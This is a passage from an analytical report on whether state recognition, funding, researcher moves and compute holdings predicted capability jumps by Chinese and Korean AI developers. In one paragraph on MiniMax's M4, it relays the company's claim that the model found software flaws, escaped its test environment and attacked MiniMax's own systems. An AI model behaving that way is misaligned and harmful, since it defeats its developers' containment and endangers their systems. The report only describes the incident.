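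The scoring system explains how this could happen. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user reviews for 25. The AA index accounted for only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and a government agency's own tests for the other 15, according to iNews24's *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (2026). After the ministry converted the results, the gap between the best and worst teams was only 4 points on benchmarks but 5 on user reviews, which was enough to cancel Motif's advantage.

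Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores. The ministry defended its weighting, and Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung had already praised Motif's technology while saying that its model was less usable and less widely applicable. Considering those qualities is a defensible way to choose a national model, since developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks and still produce something few people want to use. But surviving the competition is weak evidence of a coming jump in capability, because the judges weren't assessing capability alone.

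Even the first round's benchmark scores predicted the second round's results poorly. LG had the highest benchmark score in January, 33.6 out of 40, and scored lowest in August.

Without Motif, the best Korean model scored 37 in August against 63 for Claude Opus 5, the best in the world, a gap of 26 points. The ministry reports a gap of 16 points, down from 19 in January, according to *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*, but its August figure includes Motif. The index changed version between January and August, so the comparison between the two months is doubtful with or without Motif.

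By 2 December the surviving teams looked weaker. On the latest version of the index, Upstage's newest model scored 14, SK Telecom's 9 and LG's 8, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 66. ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能* (2026), which relays these scores from a Korean report, adds that Motif was no longer listed. LG has since released an improved model, K-EXAONE 2.5. *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) reports that in LG's own tests, the new model beat DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on three of four measures but lost to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on three of four.

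Motif provides the best evidence from Korea for taking state selection seriously. The ministry selected Motif in February, and six months later the company had the strongest model outside the two leading countries. This doesn't count as a hit, because nine companies still had better models. An analyst who followed the ministry's next decision would also have stopped watching Motif in August.

The ministry will choose two finalists in February 2027. Until then, it is increasing the number of Nvidia B200 chips it lends the remaining teams from about 768 to about 1,000. If the chips matter more than the judges' skill at spotting talent, the three teams could still catch up with Motif.

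### DeepSeek after the meetings

DeepSeek's founder met Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out and attended Xi's symposium four weeks later. No other Chinese model developer had received so much official attention. DeepSeek was also second on the ECI at the time, so it started from a much better position than most recognised companies.

Its next flagship, V4 Pro, did not come out until April 2026, 14 months after the symposium, and was about eight months behind the frontier. It ranked 13th in MEO Advisors' June table, and seven other companies had a better model. After an August update, it scored 53 on the AA index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 with about one sixty-third as many parameters, which Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*, called "truly astonishing".

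V4 did better on price. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) calculates that V4 Pro cost about one-eleventh as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for input and one thirty-fifth as much for output. It also ran on Huawei chips. Someone who thinks low cost was the real surprise of January 2025 could call V4 a second success of the same kind. But DeepSeek's recognition will become a false alarm for a jump in capability in February 2027 unless the company releases a much stronger model in the next few weeks.

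Official attention may even have slowed DeepSeek down. The *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips after R1, and that technical problems in training on them delayed its next model. If the report is accurate, recognition brought pressure to serve a national goal, which for a time conflicted with building the best model.

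### Xi's symposium and Xiaomi

Xi's symposium on 17 February 2025 was for private business in general. The speakers included Lei Jun of Xiaomi and the heads of the car maker BYD and the animal feed producer New Hope. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng sat in the audience, and representatives of Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Meituan also attended. Those four companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi all develop AI models, so an analyst who treated attendance as a sign of a coming breakthrough would have had at least six companies to watch.

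Xiaomi, known for phones, household devices and, more recently, electric cars, published its first MiMo language model ten weeks after the symposium. By June 2026 its MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 54 on the AA index, level with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and one point behind the best open-weight model. In September Xiaomi reported that the next version, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.3 on a revised index, just ahead of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44.

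Xiaomi, a phone maker, went from having no prominent model to the top of the open-weight ranking in 19 months. Few people would have predicted that in February 2025, and Xiaomi is arguably the most unexpected entrant among the recognised companies.

The lead was fragile, however. In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that private test questions or hidden answers made up 60 per cent of it, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. 杨's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash now had the highest scores among models whose weights were already public, at 32 each. MiMo-V2.6-Pro also did poorly on SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation, in November. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) gives it 34.6 points, against 61.5 for the best Chinese model and 36.4 for Xiaomi's own smaller Flash version.

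The change also widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader from 3 points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The old index probably overstated how capable open-weight models were, which weakens every claim that a recognised company "led open-weight models" on it.

Even if Xiaomi counts as a hit by February, the symposium will have been a weak clue. Nothing suggests that officials invited Lei because they knew about his plans for language models. Xiaomi was one of the largest private companies in China, which explains the invitation, and it had the money to build models and hire from DeepSeek. An analyst could have learned its size from its accounts.

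### MiniMax and the premier's second invitation

On 19 January 2026, MiniMax founder Yan Junjie attended Li Qiang's annual symposium on the government work report. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier* counts him as the second guest from a company that builds foundation models, after Liang. The count evidently leaves out Robin Li, who attended in 2024 but whose company, Baidu, is mainly a search engine.

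An invitation like this is much rarer than the labels discussed earlier. China had 1,245 registered generative AI services at the end of October 2026, according to ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA, diseñada para aprovechar los chips* (2026), while Geopolitechs' list includes only two founders. If the premier's staff were good at spotting companies before they succeeded, the invitation could be a strong indicator.

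MiniMax was already fairly well known when Yan met the premier on 19 January. Its M2 model, released on 27 October 2025, had set a record for open-weight models on the AA index, as Willison (2025) noted two days later in *MiniMax M2 & Agent*. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong on 9 January, and they more than doubled on the first day, so anyone who read stock-market news already had a reason to watch it.

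After the meeting, MiniMax released M2.5 in February and M3 in June. M3 scored 55 on the earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, which would have made it the leading open-weight model once MiniMax published the weights. But on 17 June, Artificial Analysis reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had scored 51 on the revised index, 7 points more than M3. Even before that, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba all had better models than M3, so it did not meet the standard for a hit.

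M4 followed on 3 December. MiniMax (2026) claims that M4 is at the frontier "of both Chinese and open-source models" on most tasks. The company also admits that it is well behind the best non-Chinese models, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The evaluation company Vals AI ranked M4 15th of 45 models, with 61.65 per cent on its general index.

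M4 ranks 15th overall, but some of its other results would interest a government more than its ranking and could alarm security officials. MiniMax says that during development the model found many serious security flaws in widely used software, then combined several of them to escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax reduced these abilities in the public version. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the account.

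MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 48 per cent the next day. Under the scoring rule, the company has until January 2028. Nearly 11 months in, it has made steady progress but has not come as close to the frontier as R1 or K3 did.

### The developers the premier had not invited

If MiniMax's founder, Yan, was only the second founder of a model company to attend the premier's symposium, then the founders of Moonshot and Zhipu had not attended by January 2026. Six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, the strongest candidate for a second DeepSeek. An analyst who used the symposium to choose companies that year would have picked MiniMax and missed Moonshot.

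The November SuperCLUE results also show no pattern. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model, with 61.5 points, followed by DeepSeek at 59.0 and Zhipu at 50.7. MiniMax's two models scored about 42, similar to several other companies' models and behind Alibaba and Tencent. The two invited developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, therefore came second and roughly sixth, while the other two came first and third.

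Zhipu has had another kind of recognition, state investment. In March 2025 investment funds owned by the city of Hangzhou joined a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan (about $137 million). Fifteen months later GLM-5.2 took the open-weight lead, scoring 11 points more than GLM-5.1, a model of the same size. On the evidence so far this was not a hit, although the improvement was large and could count in favour of state investment as an indicator. By October Zhipu's best open model was 26 points behind the leader, and Moonshot and Google were also well ahead of it.

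Moonshot may have had official support that attracted less attention than a meeting with the premier. Chinese cities and state funds invest in many technology companies, and a wider definition of recognition would include more of them. It would also produce more false alarms, as with the high-tech label.

### State investment in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's funding history has the clearest dates for comparing recognition with success. The company relied on money from High-Flyer and its founder for its first three years. In April 2026 it released V4, and people were discussing an investment of at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. The round closed in June at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), and by then the valuation had passed $50 billion.

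The national AI fund invested in DeepSeek directly, kept voting rights and could sell its stake at any time, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, had no voting rights and could not sell for five years. These details come from the American news site The Information, and Reuters could not immediately verify them.

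The second round, in October, was about twice as large, at 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). State investors supplied about 27 per cent of it, compared with 2 per cent of the first, according to DoNews's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which again cites The Information. The state's contribution therefore rose from about 1 billion yuan to about 28 billion. The summary of The Information's original article, *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, confirms that state-backed institutions took part but does not include the percentages. Company registration records also show state involvement, with the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors listed in November, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

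The simplest reading is that recognition followed success. The state invested a small amount in DeepSeek 17 months after R1 and a large amount 21 months after it, when the company was already famous. The premier invited Liang 25 days after V3 and Yan 12 weeks after M2. The national AI team consisted of companies that were already leaders.

DeepSeek's dates are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the company first accepted outside money in June 2026. Officials who had admired it since 2023 had no earlier round to join. The jump from 2 to 27 per cent could reflect growing confidence among officials, or Liang, who had arranged the first round to protect his control, could have become more willing to accept state money when he needed more of it. State-owned investors also don't always act for the government. China Life, an insurer that joined the second round, may simply have wanted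 a good return.

Even if state recognition follows success, it may help a developer succeed again. The Information's explanation for the size of DeepSeek's second funding round gives this some support. DeepSeek doubled its target partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising and partly to have reserves if the AI boom collapsed, so at least some of the money will probably pay for computing power. Recognition that came after DeepSeek's first surprise could therefore still help predict another.

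This is plausible. If state investment makes a difference, DeepSeek should come much closer to the frontier by October 2028 than it did with V4. But private investors supplied the other 73 per cent of the round, about 77 billion yuan, so DeepSeek could have bought many chips without the state. An analyst would do better to follow the total raised than the state's share, unless the state's presence persuaded the private investors to join. Tencent and the battery maker CATL, at least, needed little persuasion from the state, since they were already among the largest investors in June, when its share was still tiny.

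A better test would compare two developers with similar records, only one of which had state recognition. DeepSeek and Moonshot are the closest to such a pair. Moonshot, which didn't have the meetings, was slightly ahead in the summer of 2026, when its K3 came about 2 points closer to the ECI record than DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro. But Moonshot had Alibaba's backing, while DeepSeek had only just begun to raise outside money, so the comparison can't separate the effect of state recognition from that of a rich investor.

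## Research ties and the movement of researchers

Governments mostly recognised AI developers that had already succeeded. Researchers choose an employer before its next model exists, so their choices might provide earlier information. Author lists, university partnerships and announcements of new recruits make many of these choices public, often with a date.

### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

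*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers everyone credited on the five main papers DeepSeek had published by the release of R1. Its data come from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that lists each author's publications, citations and past employers.

The five papers list 223 researchers. Zegart and Johnston found profiles for 211 of them, and 201 of the profiles showed where the person had studied or worked. Of those 201 people, 111 (55 per cent) had only been at Chinese institutions, 86 had been at institutions both in China and abroad, and four had apparently never been at a Chinese institution. About a quarter (49 people) had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for only a year. A core group of 31 had worked on all five papers, and half of the 28 in that group with known affiliations had been abroad.

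The study is also relevant to the rumour that tied DeepSeek to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Eighteen authors had an affiliation with the academy itself, or 53 if its 153 subsidiary institutions are included. But a former student or employee is a much weaker link than a joint project. The academy is so large, with more than 840,000 publications, that most big Chinese laboratories probably employ some of its alumni.

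Many of the 223 people were not researchers. The V3 paper lists 197 authors, and almost a quarter of them had labelled data (30) or worked in business or compliance (17).

Zegart and Johnston concluded from the citation figures that DeepSeek's staff were "not so green after all", although press coverage had described them as young and inexperienced. They also compared the staff with the 265 people credited on OpenAI's safety report for o1.

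| Group | Median publications | Median citations | Mean citations | Median h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, all authors | 24 | 249 | 1,059 | 7 |
| DeepSeek, core group | 51 | 501 | 1,554 | 10 |
| OpenAI, o1 authors | 16 | 338 | 4,403 | 6 |

An h-index of 7 means that an author has seven papers with at least seven citations each. The typical DeepSeek author had a slightly higher h-index than the typical OpenAI author, but fewer citations. DeepSeek looks clearly stronger only when its core group is compared with everyone on OpenAI's list. It would be fairer to compare that group with the few dozen people who led the work on o1. OpenAI also publishes less of its research, which gives its staff fewer chances to be cited.

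Even if the figures are right, a forecaster using median h-index would have ranked these two laboratories in the wrong order in early 2025, because OpenAI had the better model but the lower median.

### Whether the profiles belong to the right people

Many different Chinese names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet, so a catalogue can easily merge several people into one. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) checked OpenAlex against publication lists they had compiled for 900 scholars from each of China, the United States and Europe. Of the Chinese scholars, 87 had more than one profile in OpenAlex and 72 had none.

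In information technology and electronics, the profiles included over 90 per cent of the papers they should have, but in all three regions they also included many papers by other people. Zhao and Chen used language models to compile their own lists, so those lists may also contain mistakes. Zhao and Chen also sampled authors in leading journals, whereas AI researchers publish mostly at conferences or online.

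The DeepSeek data show signs of the same problem. The authors' profiles list American institutions such as Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a fuel cell manufacturer. Some of these affiliations may be genuine, since a person who labels medical data could have worked in a hospital. But the study also counts Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang among the researchers who moved to the United States and stayed, even though both belong to the core group that worked on every DeepSeek paper.

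DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is another doubtful case. The study describes him as moving repeatedly between China and the United States. According to Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025), he graduated from Zhejiang University and said of the people who built V2 that "they are all local". He ran a hedge fund in Hangzhou for years before founding DeepSeek, so his profile probably includes papers by someone else with the same name.

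OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* tells analysts to "never assume that a bibliometric match is a definitive signal of a connection". In one example, an algorithm linked a company called Engineering-Physics, Inc. to a Russian institute on a sanctions list because their names shared two words.

When a profile merges two people, it gains publications, citations and often a foreign employer, which would make DeepSeek's staff look more experienced and more international than they are. Split profiles have the opposite effect, but Zhao and Chen's results suggest they are the smaller problem in this field. The finding that most of the staff never left China is therefore probably correct, and the true share may be even higher. The claim that they were experienced researchers is more doubtful, because a median of 24 publications seems high for a team that Liang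 described as recent graduates, doctoral students who had not yet finished and a few people who had graduated some years earlier.

### The 2026 update

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by Johnston and Zegart that added DeepSeek's papers on V3.2 (December 2025) and V4 (April 2026). The number of authors rose to 356, despite a stricter rule for including them. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had only ever been at Chinese institutions, compared with 55.2 per cent a year earlier.

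This small decline means little, because the share of authors without a known affiliation rose from 10 per cent to 24 per cent. The true figure would be 65 per cent if all 85 of these authors had spent their whole careers in China, and 41 per cent if none had. The higher end is more likely, since the authors whose profiles showed no affiliation in 2025 had published very little and were probably junior staff.

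The figures for the core group are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The update reports that 31 people worked on all seven papers, the same number as on the first five. If both counts follow the same rule, they must be the same 31 people. One of them is Luo Fuli, who announced a month before the V3.2 paper came out that she had joined Xiaomi. The counting rule may have changed, or DeepSeek may have kept crediting people after they left, in which case author lists are a poor way to detect departures.

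In the update, ten members of the core group had also never been abroad, whereas the 2025 data implied 14. Four people are unlikely to have gained a foreign employer in the meantime while still writing DeepSeek's papers, so OpenAlex may have revised their profiles. The group's earlier median citation count also differs, at roughly 700 in the update and 501 in the 2025 paper.

The median citation count across all authors rose from 249 to 681. The Hoover Institution attributes part of this rise to the attention that DeepSeek's 2025 work received. Every author of a paper gets full credit for its citations, so if the R1 paper gained 1,000 citations, each of its roughly 200 authors gained 1,000, whether they had designed the training method or labelled data. An analyst comparing laboratories by citations in 2026 would have rated DeepSeek's staff highly partly because R1 had succeeded.

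### Using author lists to make a forecast

*Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Zegart and Johnston, calls DeepSeek's success an "early-warning signal" that America's advantage in talent is shrinking. The study supports that argument reasonably well, since it shows that a laboratory could get close to the frontier with staff who had mostly trained in China. Zegart and Johnston did not set out to predict which company would succeed.

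A forecaster would need the same figures for laboratories that did not surprise anyone, such as Baichuan or iFlytek. The study includes none of these, and its only comparison is with OpenAI, which was also a success. Chinese companies recruit mainly in China, so a high share of staff who never left the country is probably normal among them. If so, a high share has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it barely helps to predict which laboratory will make a sudden jump.

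DeepSeek's author lists showed before R1 that its research team was growing. DeepSeek credited 105 people with research and engineering on the V2 paper of May 2024 and 148 on the V3 paper seven months later, a 41 per cent increase. The total number of authors is a worse measure of growth, because DeepSeek also began to credit staff whom its first paper had listed separately. The team was also stable. All four people named as core contributors to a coding model in June 2024 later became core contributors to R1.

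A growing, stable team is a sensible reason to take a laboratory more seriously. However, the larger staff count appeared less than a month before R1. The same paper also reported V3's results, which were more informative than the number of authors.

### Ties to universities

Zhipu has one of the closest ties to a university of any leading Chinese developer. It grew out of a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2019, and the Tsinghua professor Tang Jie helped found it. None of its models has yet caused a surprise comparable to R1 or Kimi K3.

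DeepSeek's ties came mostly from recruitment. Times Higher Education reported that DeepSeek's team consisted of current students and recent graduates of universities such as Tsinghua and Peking. Marina Zhang, who studies Chinese innovation at the University of Technology Sydney, said many of them had worked at Tsinghua's AIR laboratory or Peking University's Wang Xuan Institute, and that this experience had been central to DeepSeek's rapid progress. She may be right, but the article appeared eleven days after R1's release, and graduates of the same laboratories also work for DeepSeek's competitors.

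A forecaster relying on formal partnerships would have picked larger companies than DeepSeek. Tencent had a joint laboratory with Tsinghua long before DeepSeek existed, and in 2017 Alibaba set up a joint institute with Zhejiang University, where Liang had studied.

By a rough count, a university tie narrows the search only a little. The count covers twelve well-known Chinese model developers: Alibaba, Baichuan, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, iFlytek, MiniMax, Moonshot, SenseTime, Tencent, Xiaomi and Zhipu. Two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot, have released a model that at most two other companies could beat. Tsinghua graduates or faculty founded Moonshot but not DeepSeek, which Liang founded. They also founded three of the other ten companies: Baichuan, MiniMax and Zhipu. The tie is therefore present in 50 per cent of the surprises and 30 per cent of the other companies, a likelihood ratio of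 about 1.7.

This estimate is very fragile because it rests on only two surprises. The ratio would be 3.3 if Liang had studied at Tsinghua, and zero if Moonshot's founders had studied elsewhere. A looser definition of the tie, such as recruiting from China's leading universities, would leave the odds unchanged because all twelve companies do this.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the false alarms for state recognition, also had strong university ties. It drew heavily on professors from Tsinghua and Peking universities for WuDao.

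### Luo Fuli's move to Xiaomi

A change of employer has an advantage over a university tie as a warning sign, because it has a date and involves a specific company. Luo Fuli's move is a good test. She studied computational linguistics at Peking University, worked at Alibaba's research academy, joined High-Flyer in 2022 and helped develop DeepSeek V2. Zegart and Johnston included her in their list of DeepSeek's core group, published in April 2025.

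Luo's move became public in stages, according to *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi* (Ngo, 2025). For about a year there were rumours that Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, had offered her a salary of tens of millions of yuan (10 million yuan is about $1.4 million). In October 2025 a Xiaomi paper listed her as an "independent researcher". On 12 November she confirmed that she would lead the team behind MiMo, Xiaomi's language model.

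Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash on 17 December, 35 days after the announcement. According to TMTPost (2025), Luo said it ranked among the top two open-source models in the world and was three times as fast as DeepSeek V3.2 and cheaper to run. Five weeks is very little time for a new manager to shape a large model, but Luo may have started earlier. The Standard's *AI prodigy Luo Fuli joins Xiaomis large model team* notes that she did not say when she joined. The October paper suggests that she was already working with Xiaomi by then, but outsiders cannot tell when her influence began.

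Her next model first appeared anonymously, under the name Hunter Alpha, on 11 March 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. It had about a trillion parameters, could handle a million tokens at once and was free. When Reuters questioned the chatbot, it gave May 2025 as the cutoff for its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. Many people concluded that DeepSeek was secretly testing V4. A week later Xiaomi revealed that Hunter Alpha was an early version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro, as The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reported.

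Luo's move had by then been public for 119 days, long enough for a competitor or government to prepare, and the news was easy to find. Yet people speculating about a mysterious Chinese model settled on DeepSeek rather than the company that had just hired one of DeepSeek's best-known researchers. Luo herself later linked the two companies when people asked why her team moved so fast, replying that she had seen it "firsthand building DeepSeek R1".

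Xiaomi had shown other signs that it was serious about AI besides hiring Luo. It had launched MiMo in April 2025, seven months before the announcement. Press reports linked her recruitment to plans for a cluster of 10,000 AI chips and a larger research budget, according to KrASIA's *Former DeepSeek researcher joins Xiaomi* (2025). In December, The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources its self developed AI large model* quoted Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, as saying that the company would invest 200 billion yuan (about $28 billion) in research and development across its businesses. Luo may have been responsible for Xiaomi's progress in AI, or Xiaomi may have been able to hire her because it had already decided to spend heavily.

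The later results are mixed. In April 2026 Xiaomi published MiMo-V2.5-Pro and claimed that it beat DeepSeek's V4 Pro on several benchmarks. The Standard's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.5 Pro model under MIT license, topping benchmarks* reports that Luo's team has 100 people. VietTimes' *Thiên tài AI” 9X La Phúc Lỵ* reports that a MiMo-V2.5 model also topped OpenRouter's weekly ranking by usage, and that Xiaomi promoted Luo to its highest staff grade about ten months after she joined. Usage is an unreliable measure of capability because developers also choose models for their low prices. Xiaomi lost its lead among open-weight models on the independent index that Artificial Analysis rebuilt in October.

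Luo's move is undecided until November 2027 under the two-year rule used for state recognition. It has already been more informative than Lei Jun's seat at President Xi's symposium, because it concerned language models specifically and pointed to one company. An analyst could extend the test by recording where the other 30 people on the 2025 list go next, before anyone knows how their new employers will perform.

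### Meta and other large recruitment campaigns

Meta hired on a much larger scale. In June 2025, after a disappointing response to its Llama 4 models, it paid about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It then put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI laboratory and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reportedly offering some more than $100 million.

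The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, after about nine months. It did not set a record on the ECI, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above it in July without a comparable campaign. Meta has until June 2027 under the two-year rule. It also spent so much on chips in the same period that a success would be hard to attribute to the new staff.

Meta's campaign was also so public that a strong model would have surprised few people. News outlets reported individual job offers for weeks, and competitors knew whom they had lost. A quiet move such as Luo's can be more informative because fewer people have taken it into account.

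Microsoft made a similar bet in March 2024, when it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection. In June 2024 Amazon hired the chief executive of another start-up, Adept, and much of his team. Both companies later released their own models, but neither produced one near the frontier within two years. As predictors of a jump in capability, both hires were false positives.

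Two companies that began with a group of experienced researchers did much better. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in early 2021. The first Claude came out a little over two years later, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the ECI record in June 2024. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with a team from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Almost exactly two years later, its Grok 4 led the Artificial Analysis index, although xAI never held the ECI record.

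Of these four older cases, one is a hit, one is a hit that came slightly too late, and two are false alarms. That is better than state recognition, which gave seven false alarms in seven cases. But these four cases are famous, and a complete list would include many start-ups whose well-known founders never produced a notable model. One possible reason Anthropic and xAI were hits and Microsoft and Amazon were not is that the first two depended on their own models, while Microsoft could sell OpenAI's and Amazon could sell Anthropic's. If so, an analyst should ask what a company needs its new researchers for as well as who they are.

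### Predicting which research will grow

Other researchers have tried to find promising work from publications alone, and they tested their methods on far more cases than anyone has for AI developers. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) sorts scientific papers into small clusters based on how they cite one another, with each cluster representing a community of researchers working on the same narrow problem. It combines several indicators, such as how recent a cluster's papers are, into one score and uses it to predict which clusters will grow exceptionally fast over the next three years.

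They made hundreds of thousands of these predictions for past years and compared them with what had happened. They judged accuracy against the targets of FUSE, an American intelligence research programme that had tried to detect emerging technologies in scientific papers. The method beat the targets in six of nine major fields of science and met them in 10 of the 11 disciplines within computing. Unlike the reconstructions of DeepSeek, this test includes all the clusters that never took off.

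In *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research*, Weis and Jacobson (2021) tried instead to identify important individual papers. Their program, DELPHI, uses a network that links papers, authors, institutions and journals, with data from 42 biotechnology journals between 1980 and 2019. It learns how the network around a paper changes in the first years after publication and estimates whether the paper will be in the top 5 per cent for importance. Importance means how central a paper is in the network compared with others of about the same age.

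In a blinded test on past data, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 breakthroughs in biotechnology from 1980 to 2014, but this detection rate does not measure how many false alarms it produced. Weis and Jacobson also published a list of 50 papers from 2018 that DELPHI predicted would become important. The list is a stronger test because they committed to it before the outcome was known, and anyone can check which predictions fail.

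Neither method can forecast a laboratory's next model without a large further step. Suppose that in February 2024 an analyst had correctly predicted that research on teaching language models to reason through reinforcement learning would grow rapidly. DeepSeek had just published a paper on this, but OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and many universities were also working on mathematical reasoning. The prediction would have identified an important subject but would not have singled out DeepSeek. It would also have covered a three-year period, whereas DeepSeek released R1 after eleven months.

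A research topic grows when many groups find it worth pursuing, and one group can fail without affecting the total, while a model's success depends on a single company's data, chips and engineering, much of which the company never describes in public. Some of the growth in research on reasoning models came after DeepSeek's R1, because the company had published a method that others could copy.

An analyst could still use the two approaches together, finding a fast-growing topic and then checking which small developers have published original work on it. In early 2024 this might have put DeepSeek on a short list. It would work less well for laboratories that keep their research secret, because a company that stopped publishing would look inactive under both methods. A sudden silence can be a clue, though, as some physicists found during the Second World War.

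## Money and computing power

Money and computing power should be the strongest ecosystem indicators, because they help to cause capability and come before it. A laboratory has to buy or rent chips before it can train a large model, even if it stops publishing papers.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute (the number of calculations in a training run) of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent.

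One study of 809 models attributes 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. But this figure rests on two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had the best scores in the first and last periods of the study. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 per cent of the differences in score. Models from the same developer also vary in how efficiently they use compute. After adjusting for release date, the most efficient tenth got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth. An analyst who knew exactly how many chips a laboratory had could therefore still badly misjudge the capability of its next model.

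### High-Flyer's clusters

In 2020 High-Flyer began operating Firefly-1, a cluster of 1,100 Nvidia A100 chips that cost 200 million yuan. A year later it completed Firefly-2, which had about 10,000 A100s and cost 1 billion yuan. Together they cost about $165 million. Baptista, who reviewed the company's history for Reuters in January 2025, found these figures on its website and in its WeChat posts. At an Nvidia conference in 2022, High-Flyer's researchers explained how they trained models efficiently on Firefly-2. High-Flyer already had its chips when the United States banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022.

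The Chinese business press had published all this by 23 May 2023, a week after DeepSeek registered its Beijing company. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) included an interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and gave the size and cost of both clusters. It cited another Chinese outlet's count of no more than five companies in China with over 10,000 graphics chips. It added that people commonly regarded 10,000 A100s as the minimum for training a large model from scratch.

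The clusters were rare, and they met the criteria that High-Flyer's high-tech certificate did not. Outsiders could see them, they were suited to AI, and they came before the capability. Even an analyst who noticed them only in May 2023 would have had a lead time of 20 months.

The rarity of such large clusters doesn't by itself make them a strong predictor. Of the twelve well-known Chinese developers compared earlier for their university ties, DeepSeek had such a cluster and Moonshot did not. If the other four owners are all among the twelve, then one of the two surprises (50 per cent) and four of the ten other companies (40 per cent) had one, a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. The ratio is low because giants such as Baidu also had plenty of chips. Someone looking for an unexpected entrant could reasonably exclude the giants. The July 2024 interview that Schneider and colleagues translated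 describes DeepSeek as the only other company with 10,000 A100s, so this narrower search would have found only DeepSeek and missed Moonshot.

Some people who knew about the chips were unimpressed. According to Fortune (2025), one of Liang's business partners recalled him talking about a 10,000-chip cluster when they first met and said, "We didn’t take him seriously." The partner thought only companies like ByteDance and Alibaba could build one. A sceptic could also have assumed a hedge fund wanted the chips for trading. Liang told 于 that trading alone would have needed only a few cards, but he had an obvious interest in saying so.

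In August 2024, five months before R1, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024) gave foreign engineers a detailed account of how DeepSeek had built Firefly-2 from a cheaper version of the A100. Each machine had 83 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's standard equivalent at 60 per cent of the price, and savings on the network brought the cost of the whole cluster down to about half. The paper also proposed a design for the next cluster, which would train mixture-of-experts models. It is both a technical signal and an ecosystem indicator, because it showed how well DeepSeek's engineers used their hardware and how much they had.

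DeepSeek trained V3 on a different cluster from Firefly-2. It reported using just over 2,000 H800s, a later chip that Nvidia had adapted to American export rules, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which would have taken about eight weeks. Firefly-2 was a sign that Liang intended to train large models and employed people who could do it, but an analyst who assumed that DeepSeek still had only A100s would have underestimated the company.

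### How much hardware DeepSeek had

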